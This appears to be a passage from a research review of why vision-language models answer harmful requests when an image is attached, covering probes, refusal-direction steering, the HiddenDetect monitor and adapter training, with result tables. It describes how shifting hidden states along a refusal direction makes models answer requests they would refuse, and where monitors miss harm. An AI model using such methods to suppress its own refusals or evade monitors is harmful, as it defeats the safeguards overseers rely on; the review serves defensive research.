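If w_harm is (1, 0) and w_refusal is (0, 1), a shift of (−3, 0) hides the harm, while a shift of (0, −3) leaves the harm readable but suppresses the refusal.

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal is suppressed when a model answers a harmful request. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Linear probes on the middle and late layers separated the three groups almost perfectly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm even when they fail to refuse.

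The separation between refused and answered requests is not very surprising, because the probe reads the model's state at the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins. The state before "I'm sorry" should differ from the state before the first step of a set of instructions.

Harmful and harmless requests are also easy to separate in these data. The harmful requests were explicit in the text, so their wording could identify them. The harmless ones came from LLaVA's ordinary training data, so the two groups differed in source and probably in image style.

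Wei and colleagues also found warnings in many of the harmful answers. A model that adds "hacking is illegal" has connected the request with illegality. But their list of warning phrases also included "please note that" and "it is essential to", which can appear in ordinary advice, so their count overstates how often the models acknowledged the harm.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They subtracted the average state of refused requests from that of answered ones and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction a. For each input, they measured how far adding the image had moved the state along a:

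shift = a · (h_image − h_text)

The correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts this movement if it makes up a large enough part of the whole shift, meaning that the cosine between the whole shift and the direction a exceeds 0.2. The corrected state then has the same position along a as the state for the request without an image. The calculation resembles ShiftDC's, but it uses a refusal direction instead of a harm direction, and its reference is a request with no caption.

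On HADES, a test of harmful requests with related images, JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing only half the movement along the direction gave 46.2%, and removing an equally long component in a random direction gave 84.2%. Pushing originally refused requests the other way made the model answer 68 to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for random directions. These results show that the direction controls refusal in LLaVA, but not that the model recognised the harm, because a push along this direction could change the response whether or not it did.

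The image's content also affected the size of the shift. With the text held constant, pictures that CLIP rated as more similar to the request moved the state further along direction a and produced more harmful answers. Reducing the noise in a picture had the same effect. A constant offset can't account for these differences, so re-centring would leave some of the shift in place.

Wei and colleagues also compared the corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The safety tests in this table use explicit harmful requests with a picture and printed words. ScienceQA is a set of school science questions.

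| Correction | Unsafe rate, HADES | Unsafe rate, MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 32.1 | 64.0% |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 30.0 | 64.1% |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 15.3 | 45.2% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 31.6 | 64.0% |

ShiftDC and CMRM look much worse here than in their original papers. Liu and colleagues reported that CMRM lowered LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy by only about two points, compared with nearly 19 here. Implementation differences may explain this, especially since two formulas in the CMRM paper give the correction opposite signs. The result also depends on the model. On ShareGPT4V-7B, ShiftDC lowered the HADES rate from 71.7% to 26.5%. The comparison favours JRS-Rem, but JRS-Rem's developers ran it. They also took the refusal direction from HADES, although directions from two other datasets worked almost as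 well.

### Models, data or probes?

The choice of model can't explain the conflict between Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, because both studied LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from their data. Zou and colleagues used requests whose harm was only in the image, so their probe could succeed only if the model had extracted evidence of harm from the picture. Wei and colleagues used requests whose harm was in the words, so a probe could succeed without any visual evidence. A model could recognise typed harm despite an accompanying image and still miss harm that appears only in the image.

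Wei and colleagues argue that requests where only the image is harmful are a poor test of whether a model recognises harm. Fraud and privacy violations are harder to show in a picture than a bomb is, and rewording a request to remove the harm from the text changes more than the modality. These objections are fair, and they mean that the 65% accuracy partly reflects ambiguous pictures. But excluding image-only cases leaves open whether a model recognises visible harm.

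The design of the probes matters too. Zou and colleagues gave their harmless requests the same three image formats as the harmful ones, so their probe couldn't rely on format. Wei and colleagues didn't match the formats in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that a probe trained on harmful and harmless labels may learn to detect content such as weapons instead of the mechanism behind refusal. They instead compare harmful requests the model refused with harmless ones it answered. These groups still differ in content, so they follow the probe with interventions on the model.

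*V-DEAL* (2026) supports a position between these two. It paired harmful videos with harmless questions and projected the hidden states of six models onto a refusal direction. These inputs scored higher than harmless text but usually lower than harmful text. The hidden states therefore reflected the visible harm to some degree, but not strongly enough to produce a reliable refusal. Because the projection measures refusal signals, a weak score could reflect weak recognition of harm, a weak link from recognition to refusal, or both.

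Most plausibly, there are two failures. When the harm is in the text, the model can probably still recognise it, but the image suppresses refusal. When the harm is only in the image, recognition may fail as well. A direct test would measure harm and refusal scores for two versions of each input, one with the harm in the text and one with it in the image. It would also need harmless requests with matching wording and images.

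For explicit requests, images seem to suppress refusal much less often in newer models. On HADES, Wei and colleagues measured unsafe rates without any correction of 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues tested ten models newer than LLaVA-1.5. For seven of them, adding a harmful image to a harmful typed request changed the refusal rate by 5 percentage points or less. Among the other three, the rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.2% to 67.8% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and rose by 10 points for Qwen3-VL-2B. The large shifts in LLaVA are therefore a poor guide to how current models treat harmful text with an image.

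### Monitoring hidden states

If a model holds a warning signal that it fails to act on, a separate monitor could use it. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor, *HiddenDetect*, which works in four steps:

1. Collect words associated with refusal or danger, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "warning", and make a vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary.
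2. At each layer, use the logit lens to turn the last token's hidden state into a score for every word.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between these scores and r.
4. Add up the similarities over the layers that best separate a few harmful and harmless examples, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

The method requires no training. Its word list mixes signs of refusal with signs of danger, so it can be used without deciding between the two explanations. But this also means a high score doesn't show whether the model is about to refuse or has only detected something dangerous.

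Jiang and colleagues found that the signal tended to be weaker and to peak later for harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, especially requests that included generated images. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the most useful layers were 16 to 29. Multiplying the weights in those layers by 1.1 raised refusals from 33 to 47 on a set of harmless requests containing suspicious words. The layers therefore influence refusal, but strengthening them makes the model overcautious.

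The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (text) | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| MM-SafetyBench (mainly images) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg (harmful words in images) | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

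The near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench probably overstate how well the monitor detects harm. The harmless examples came from MM-Vet, so the monitor may have benefited from differences between the two datasets other than harmfulness. XSTest is a harder test because it includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and the scores there are lower.

AUROC also can't show whether one threshold works for both text and images. Adding the same number to every image's score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC for images stays the same. In the four-vector example, the direction (1, 0, −1) has a perfect AUROC of 1 on the two images and on the two descriptions, but the threshold set on the descriptions misses the harmful image. A developer who wants a monitor to treat both formats alike would need to set one threshold, then compare the rates of missed harm and false alarms on text with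 those on images.

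## Does safety learned from text reach harm that is only visible?

Safety learned from text partly carries over to harm that appears only in images or video. Steering several recent models with a refusal direction computed from typed requests makes them refuse harmful images and videos more often, so refusal must rely partly on the same mechanism for text and images. Without such steering, most models refuse harm in a picture less reliably than harm in words. A text direction may also trigger refusals without capturing much of what makes a picture harmful.

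### A refusal direction from text, applied to images

Harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images, which makes a direction that works for both attractive. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed one from typed requests alone. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, keeping those that the model refused or answered as expected. With the resulting refusal direction d, scaled to length 1, they steered each model by

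h′ = h + α(h · d)d

If h · d is positive, the hidden state moves towards refusal. If it is negative, the state moves away from refusal.

The researchers then asked three models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. At most layers, steering made the models refuse more of the harmful pictures than of the harmless ones, even though the researchers had computed the steering direction without using any pictures. But steering also caused many unnecessary refusals. Steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

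A possible reason is that harmful and harmless pictures both had a high cosine similarity to the refusal direction in Gemma 3's hidden states, and their averages hardly differed, so steering pushed both towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to a component that all images share, which they estimated with plain images in random colours. Subtracting the average for these plain images from a hidden state h gives the re-centred state h_c. This shouldn't remove the harm signal, because they have the format of an image but no objects.

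Suppose d is (1, 0), the coloured images average (3, 8), a harmless picture is at (2.5, 9) and a harmful one is at (4, 7). The pictures' dot products with d are 2.5 and 4, both positive, so steering would push both towards refusal. Re-centring subtracts the coloured images' average, which moves the pictures to (−0.5, 1) and (1, −1), and only the harmful one still has a positive dot product with d.

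The full method, called MARS, adds a gate. It leaves the hidden state alone if h_c · d is zero or negative, and otherwise applies

h′ = h + r d

Here r is the distance from h_c to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for accepted text. This limit should keep the steered state in a region the model normally uses. The gate is either on or off, so a picture barely on the refusal side gets a push of length r, just as a clearly harmful one does. MARS steers at a single layer, chosen without harmful images, and only while the model produces the first token of its reply.

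The table shows the share of harmless and harmful pictures that five models refused to caption.

| Model | No steering (harmless / harmful) | MARS without re-centring | Full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
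| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

Re-centring made the biggest difference in Molmo2, which otherwise refused nearly everything. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked almost as well as with 128, as one would expect if the offset is much the same for every image. This is good causal evidence that part of the modality offset can lie along the refusal direction and make a threshold of zero unreliable. However, the error comes from the steering method, since without steering all five models captioned at least 99.5% of the harmless pictures.

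Captioning is also an odd test of safety because it counts every refusal to describe a harmful picture as a success, even though a content moderator or a blind user may have a good reason to want the description. The test with harmful images from HADES is closer to ordinary misuse. It paired each image with a neutral instruction to explain how to perform the activity shown. MARS raised refusal rates, which had ranged from 17% to 65%, to between 59% (Gemma 3) and 99.5% (Qwen3.5).

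These refusal rates count replies that contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they can exaggerate the gain in safety. InternVL3.5's refusal rate on HADES rose by 72 percentage points, but the share of its replies that a safety classifier labeled safe rose by only 17, from 62.6% to 79.8%, because many of its earlier replies were harmless but contained no refusal phrase. For Gemma 3, the share of safe replies rose by 45 points, slightly more than its refusal rate did.

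MARS hardly affected four of the models' accuracy on the ordinary questions about images in MMMU. But Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, even though it had refused only 0.6% of the harmless pictures. A low refusal rate on easy captions therefore doesn't guarantee that steering won't hurt performance on other tasks.

The text direction also raised refusals when videos showing harm were paired with an innocuous question. Refusals rose from 29% to 88% for Qwen3-VL and from 26% to 78% for Qwen3.5, but only from 5% to 12% for InternVL3.5. D'Incà and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless videos, so it's unclear how selective the steering was.

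Even a model with weak text safety can contain a usable refusal direction. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only a third of the harmful typed requests, which left 33 examples for computing its refusal average. The resulting direction still raised its refusals by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on the captioning test.

### An apparent shift in the opposite direction

Images point towards refusal in Gemma 3, whereas they moved the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 towards "safe". The models may really differ, but the studies also measured different things. D'Incà and colleagues measured where images lie along the refusal direction, while Zou and colleagues measured how far an input moves when an image replaces its caption.

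In the example from the first section, refused requests average (5, 1) and accepted ones average (1, 1). An image at (2, 1) has a positive dot product with the refusal direction but lies closer to the accepted average. Relative to a caption at (1, 1), the image has moved towards refusal, but relative to one at (3, 1), it has moved towards acceptance. Gemma 3 rarely refused harmless pictures without steering, so a positive dot product alone doesn't make it refuse. Comparing each picture with its caption in Gemma 3 would show whether images move its hidden states towards refusal or acceptance.

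At least one newer model does refuse more often when it receives an image. Li and colleagues, who tested refusals in ten models, found that adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate for harmful typed requests from 85.6% to 95.6%. It also raised refusals of harmless questions from 6.1% to 15.3%. However, a blank image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests by 5.5 percentage points.

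In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in the hidden states of five older models. The first was the average shift when a harmless image was added to a request, measured at three layers of each model. The second was the direction from refused to answered requests in text alone. The cosine between them was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. Adding an image therefore moved the hidden states partly in the direction from refusing text requests to answering them. At a cosine of 0.35, though, that direction accounts for only about 12% of the squared length of the image shift (0.35²).

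Removing the text-derived direction from the hidden states raised refusals of harmful requests with images by an average of 17 points. Removing the image shift raised them by 22 points, and removing a random direction of equal length lowered them by 1 point. These figures again depend on counting refusal phrases. In another run, removing the image shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points when measured by phrases, but by only 8 when a language model judged the replies. The judge had already counted most of the unsteered replies, including vague or evasive ones, as refusals. Some of the increase in refusal phrases may therefore come from a change in how the models word refusals.

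### Harm that depends on an innocent question

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that become harmful only because of an image. For example, a user asks how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, and the image shows a woman pointing a gun at a man. In a pilot test, 98.3% of a model's responses were safe when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

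The researchers read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model didn't mention the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it recognised and responded to that part but missed what it implied. For instance, when asked about swapping the parts of a "mechanical item", the model identified the item as a pistol and then gave advice on how to do it.

Xiao and colleagues also found that, in the refusal-related layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful visual tokens received only 3.0% of the attention to images. They conclude that visual risks get too little attention. But the percentages have different denominators. An image may have hundreds of tokens and a request only a few dozen, so 3.0% could still be a large amount for each harmful visual token.

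To find out whether the response to harmful text could carry over to these cases, the researchers computed the direction from risky image-text pairs that the model answered to harmful typed requests that it refused. They calculated this direction at different layers, added it to the model's hidden states and measured the change in

R = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the reply begins with a refusal word. An increase of 2 in R multiplies the odds of such a beginning by about 7.

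Many of the directions increased R for risky pairs, especially those from layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B and from layer 20 onwards in Gemma-3-12B, but they generally increased it for benign questions too. Directions from slightly earlier layers, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, increased R much more for risky pairs than for benign questions. Xiao and colleagues interpret these earlier directions as an early form of "safety awareness" that prompts later layers to check for risk. Adding a direction earlier may also simply leave more layers in which the model can combine it with the content of the picture.

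Their method, SRT, starts from the direction whose effects on risky and benign inputs differ most. It then trains only that vector, keeping the model's weights fixed. The training loss penalises the vector if it raises refusal of risky pairs less than the original direction did. The loss also penalises changes to the model's hidden states and outputs on benign questions.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B | With SRT | Gemma-3-12B | With SRT |
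|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, harmless text and image that are harmful together (SIUO) | 46.7% | 19.8% | 68.9% | 23.4% |
| Unsafe rate, harm only in the image (VLSBench) | 34.1% | 1.5% | 69.4% | 3.0% |
| Unsafe rate, harmful words in the image (FigStep) | 28.6% | 8.2% | 31.8% | 1.0% |
| Replies both safe and helpful (SIUO) | 38.2% | 69.9% | 33.7% | 61.0% |
| Quality of answers to ordinary questions (L-Bench) | 95.1 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 81.3 |

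The VLSBench results are inflated because the training data included 300 examples from the benchmark. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SIUO instead, the unsafe rates on VLSBench were 3.2% and 2.7%, still a very large improvement. More replies were also both safe and helpful, so SRT did not just make the models refuse everything. But on HoliSafe, another test that pairs harmful images with harmless text, about 64% of replies from both models still contained no refusal phrase.

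SRT is weaker evidence than MARS that safety learned from text reaches images on its own, because its direction depends on risky image-text pairs from the start. Training the vector contributed only part of the gain. The untrained direction alone cut Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate on SIUO from 46.7% to 25.1%. In Gemma-3-12B, it cut the rate to 11.4%, lower than after training, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 62.8 to 56.0. Training brought the score back to 62.3, although MM-Vet had also supplied the training examples.

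### Safety training that uses only text

Fine-tuning a model on text alone is another way to test whether safety carries over to images. In one test, it seemed to carry over almost completely. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, and its share of safe responses on FigStep's benchmark rose from 51% to 96%. Training on images with text raised it to 99%.

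They then showed that such benchmarks often reveal the harm in the typed request, a problem they call visual leakage. On four older tests, nearly every image-text pair that a safety classifier flagged as harmful was also harmful from the text alone, so a model could pass without using the image.

The VLSBench test avoids this problem by pairing 2,241 images with neutral questions. The table shows the share of responses in which the model refused or gave a suitable warning.

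| Model | Before training | Text-only training | Training on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

For Qwen2-VL-7B, text-only training achieved about 83% of the improvement that training on images and text together did. It helped the LLaVA models much less, so how well text safety transfers depends heavily on the model. But VLSBench contains only cases that call for caution, so some of Qwen2-VL's gain could come from becoming more cautious about everything. Its MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 46.5 with text-only training and to 30.3 with training on both images and text.

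*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on threat-related images, on text and on a mixture. Images alone gave the best protection, with attack success rates 4 to 7 points lower than the mixture. The paper attributes this to text training leaving the visual pathway unchanged, so that image attacks don't activate the safety learned from text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen2-VL. An unchanged visual pathway needn't prevent that safety from working if the language model can already detect the harm in the visual input it receives.

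### Changing the image or the question

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the image from that of the question. They took 472 harmful requests and paired eight image conditions, including no image, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture and printed harmful words, with three kinds of question:

- The original harmful request.
- An unrelated harmless question.
- A neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image.

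Since the image seldom made much difference to the harmful requests, the table gives refusal rates only for the other two kinds of question.

| Model | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, printed harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.4% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.1% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
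| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.7% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 10.8% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.3% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.2% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.2% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

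When the question was harmless, the models refused 18% of the time on average if the picture was harmful and 14% if it was an ordinary photograph. Answering is usually right in these cases, so the low refusal rate is not a failure. If someone asks for a soup recipe and attaches a picture of a gun, the gun is no reason to withhold the recipe. Li and colleagues take the low rate for harmful pictures as a sign that refusal follows the text, but they label these refusals as excessive in their own table.

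The neutral instruction is a better test because the picture determines what the user is asking for. The models refused 65% of the time on average with harmful pictures and 88% with printed harmful words. The difference supports the view that words trigger refusal more reliably than pictures. It may also arise because the purpose of a request can be clearer in print than in a picture of, for example, a person holding a knife.

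Four models refused about nine in ten harmful pictures under the neutral instruction. The instruction was worded the same way every time and named no harm, so the refusals probably depended on the pictures. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models refused ordinary photographs under this instruction, so we can't tell how many refusals the wording alone causes. Still, "refusal follows the text" describes GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking much better than Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-4-31B.

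The choice of requests also favours text, because Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed without an image. Dangers that models recognise more easily in pictures were therefore unlikely to be included.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also asked how many directions in hidden-state space safety takes up. They looked for the directions at a given layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, then removed different numbers of them from the hidden states.

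If safety depends on a few directions, removing those should have nearly the same effect as removing many. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, with random directions for comparison.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
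| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect levels off at about 5 directions for text but keeps growing up to 50 for images. Li and colleagues conclude that text safety needs about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50.

The comparison with random directions makes the contrast much less clear. Removing any 50 directions disrupts how the model handles images, so the effect of removing random directions has to be subtracted. After subtraction, the fall is 25 points with one direction removed, 22 with five and 28 with fifty, so most of the specific effect on images came from a single direction.

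The text result has a different problem, since removing 100 directions reduced refusals by only 7 points. The effect levelled off early, but that doesn't show that five directions contain text safety, because nearly all the refusals remain without them. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is a better example of concentrated text safety. Removing five directions lowered its refusals by 48 points, and removing fifty lowered them by 52.

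The strongest evidence for the contrast comes from Qwen3-VL-2B. With 5 directions, refusals fell by 7 points for both images and text, but with 50 they fell by 42 points for images and only 9 for text. The difference was smaller in Qwen3-VL-32B, where the fall grew from 13 to 22 points for images and from 3 to 8 for text. Using more directions, even random ones, could account for part of the growth in both models, but Li and colleagues report a comparison with random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

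They also say that the gap between text and visual safety holds in natively multimodal models, but they counted image directions in only four models, all Qwen models that combine a language model with a separate image encoder. Their evidence from the models they class as natively multimodal concerns individual components. In nine of the ten models, including three of the four natively multimodal ones, disabling a few components that drive refusal of harmful text also reduced refusal of harmful pictures. Disabling the components they found using pictures had no consistent effect. This is evidence that the refusal mechanism is centred on text but also shared between text and images, since refusing harmful pictures partly depended on components found using text.

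### One route to refusal, many kinds of visible harm

The two bodies of evidence can both hold if many visual features feed into a route to refusal that text also uses. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score reaches 1:

refusal score = t + v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀

A harmful typed request sets t to 1, which is enough for a refusal. Each v is a visual feature, such as a gun, a wound or a bag of pills, and adds 0.4 when present. A picture with only one of these features scores 0.4, so the model answers.

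Steering by 0.6 along the refusal direction raises all these pictures to 1, so the model refuses them. A picture with none of the features reaches only 0.6, so the model still answers. The added vector makes the model act on weak signals that were already there, and contains no information about guns or wounds itself. Erasing those signals is harder, because removing the direction for guns leaves the one for pills intact. Adding one direction could therefore be enough to trigger refusal, even if fifty directions had to be removed to erase everything the model uses to recognise visible harm.

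This account fits the weak but real signal that *V-DEAL* found when it projected harmful videos onto a refusal direction. If the account is right, steering will fail where a model has extracted no sign of harm. When the harm feature adds 0, a push of 0.6 doesn't cause a refusal, and a push of 1 makes the model refuse harmless pictures too.

The video results offer some support. With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused 97% of requests involving violent crime but 69% of those involving defamation, which is harder to recognise from a scene. InternVL3.5's refusal rate also rose with MARS on violent crime, from 12% to 22%, but stayed at 0% on defamation.

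*Steering to Say No* (2026) raises a related concern, that steering the hidden states of text can overwhelm the image's contribution. Its method takes images without any text, compares the hidden states for those that should and shouldn't lead to a refusal, and trains the steering vector to point in a similar direction to the difference. Unlike MARS, this method needs example images, but it can supply visual distinctions that a direction from text lacks.

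A direct test of whether harmful images and text trigger refusal through the same direction would be to remove only the text refusal direction and measure how often the model refuses harmful pictures under a neutral instruction. If the refusals disappear but a probe can still identify guns and wounds, the direction produces refusal but isn't how the model represents visible harm. If most refusals remain, images must also trigger refusal through a separate mechanism.

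## Does training the adapter to close the gap make a model safer?

Training the adapter to place image tokens closer to text made three older models give fewer harmful answers. On LLaVA-1.5, however, it removed only about 15% of the difference in unsafe rate between the full model and its language model given only text. It helped least when the harm was in the image. Other methods have improved safety more, some without changing the adapter.

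### A correlation across five models

Yang and colleagues developed ReGap, a method that trains the adapter to close the gap, after finding that a gap left by the captioning stage tends to persist through fine-tuning. They first checked whether models with wider gaps are less safe. They measured the gap with MIR, the score that combines the gaps at all layers, and the unsafe rate with 750 harmful typed requests, each paired with a related photograph. The correlation between the two was 0.71 when they measured the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 after the captioning stage.

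With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant by the usual test, and neither figure does. The paper lists gap scores for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, each fine-tuned in two ways, and for ShareGPT4V, which has the same design but was trained on more detailed captions. Both versions of each LLaVA size share one captioning stage, so the five models have only three different gap scores at that stage (2.48, 2.69 and 3.35). The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect safety.

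### How ReGap trains the adapter

MIR is a poor training target because calculating it requires the square roots of large matrices, which is slow and numerically unstable. ReGap uses the average squared distance between every image token and every token of the caption:

L_gap = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

Here v₁ to vₘ are the image tokens that leave the adapter, and t₁ to tₙ are the word embeddings of the caption. The method adds this term to the ordinary captioning loss:

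L = L_caption + α · L_gap

The distance term starts out much larger than the captioning loss and would dominate training if the two were simply added. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the distance term by a weight α, which they set to L_caption / L_gap during a warm-up period and then keep fixed. If the captioning loss is 4 and the distance term is 2,000, α is 0.002 and each part contributes 4 to the total loss.

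Only the adapter changes at this stage, so the loss acts on its output while the word embeddings stay fixed. Training takes about 5% longer and needs no examples of harmful content.

The loss compares each image token with every word in the caption, including words for other parts of the picture, although Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching. Suppose the embeddings of "dog" and "grass" are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the image tokens for the dog and the grass match them exactly. The four squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Moving both image tokens to (2, 0) lowers the average to 1, but the model could no longer tell the dog from the grass. The distance term therefore rewards making an image's tokens more alike, and only the captioning loss counteracts this.

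The term also rewards making image tokens shorter. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured an average vector length of about 40 for LLaVA-1.5's image tokens and about 1 for its word embeddings. At those lengths, nearly all of the squared distance comes from the length of the image tokens, regardless of their direction.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table gives unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only column is for its language model, Vicuna-7B, before any visual training. Yang and colleagues included MoCa for comparison. It is a trainable module that Huang and colleagues built to align image tokens with text at every layer.

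| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5 | With ReGap | With MoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed request, generated image | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Harmful typed request, image altered to provoke harmful answers | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 59.1% |
| Harmful typed request, related photograph | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| Harm in a generated picture | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| Harm in printed words | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% | 29.0% |
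| Harm in a picture with printed words | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Harmful request printed as a list | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 48.0% |

On average, LLaVA's unsafe rate was 38.0 points above the text-only rate, and ReGap reduced that excess by 5.6 points. It removed about 28% of the excess in the first three tests, where the typed request was harmful, but about 4% in the other four, where the harm was in the image. ReGap therefore seems to help the model refuse harmful text when an image is attached, but it does little to help the model respond safely to harm shown or written in the image.

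ReGap and MoCa both had their largest effect on harmful requests with related photographs. Yang and colleagues calculated their correlations on the same test, so the link between the gap and safety may be weaker on other tests.

The gap shrank much more than the unsafe rate. After fine-tuning, LLaVA's MIR was 3.81 without ReGap and 1.85 with it. MIR is a logarithm, so the underlying sum of gaps fell by about 86%. If the gap were the main reason for LLaVA's harmful answers, closing this much of it should have removed far more than 15% of the excess. But the relationship may not be proportional, and the remaining gap could include the part that matters most for refusal.

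Where and when the researchers applied the loss also mattered. On the test with related photographs, the unsafe rate was 52.0% when they applied it at the adapter's output, but about 63% when they applied it at the first three layers or the last layer. On the test with generated images, both alternatives did slightly worse than the original model. Applying the loss during fine-tuning hardly helped with the photographs (67.0%) and sometimes left the model unable to produce useful output. Yang and colleagues think the loss constrains the model too much at that stage.

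### Larger gains on other models

ReGap had larger effects on the other two models. It reduced ShareGPT4V's average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's from 54.4% to 30.1%. Unlike LLaVA, ShareGPT4V also improved when the harmful request was printed as a list, from 46.9% to 35.1%.

These results are harder to interpret because both models were trained on reduced data. Yang and colleagues used a quarter of ShareGPT4V's data, and some of MiniGPT-4's was unavailable. MiniGPT-4 couldn't follow the instructions in tests where the harm was in the image, so its average covers only harmful typed requests. A model can also produce fewer harmful answers because it answers badly in general. The researchers read all the responses to check that they were reasonable, but reported scores on ordinary tasks only for LLaVA.

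Yang and colleagues also combined ReGap with two robust image encoders, SimCLIP and RobustCLIP. Robust encoders learn to give an image nearly the same embedding after an attacker slightly alters it. SimCLIP alone reduced LLaVA's average unsafe rate to 44.2%, and adding ReGap reduced it to 33.5%. The combined reduction of 16.9 points is larger than the sum of the separate reductions, 11.8 points. The unsafe rates with RobustCLIP were almost identical. Adding ReGap to CMRM, which steers hidden states, gave an unsafe rate of 40.5%.

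The paper says that such combinations make the model as safe as a text-only one, but in its own results even 33.5% is nearly three times the text-only rate of 12.4%.

### A smaller gap or a weaker image?

ReGap could work by making images more compatible with text, or just by reducing their influence on the model's output. When images have less influence, the model behaves more like a text-only model, which refuses harmful typed requests more often.

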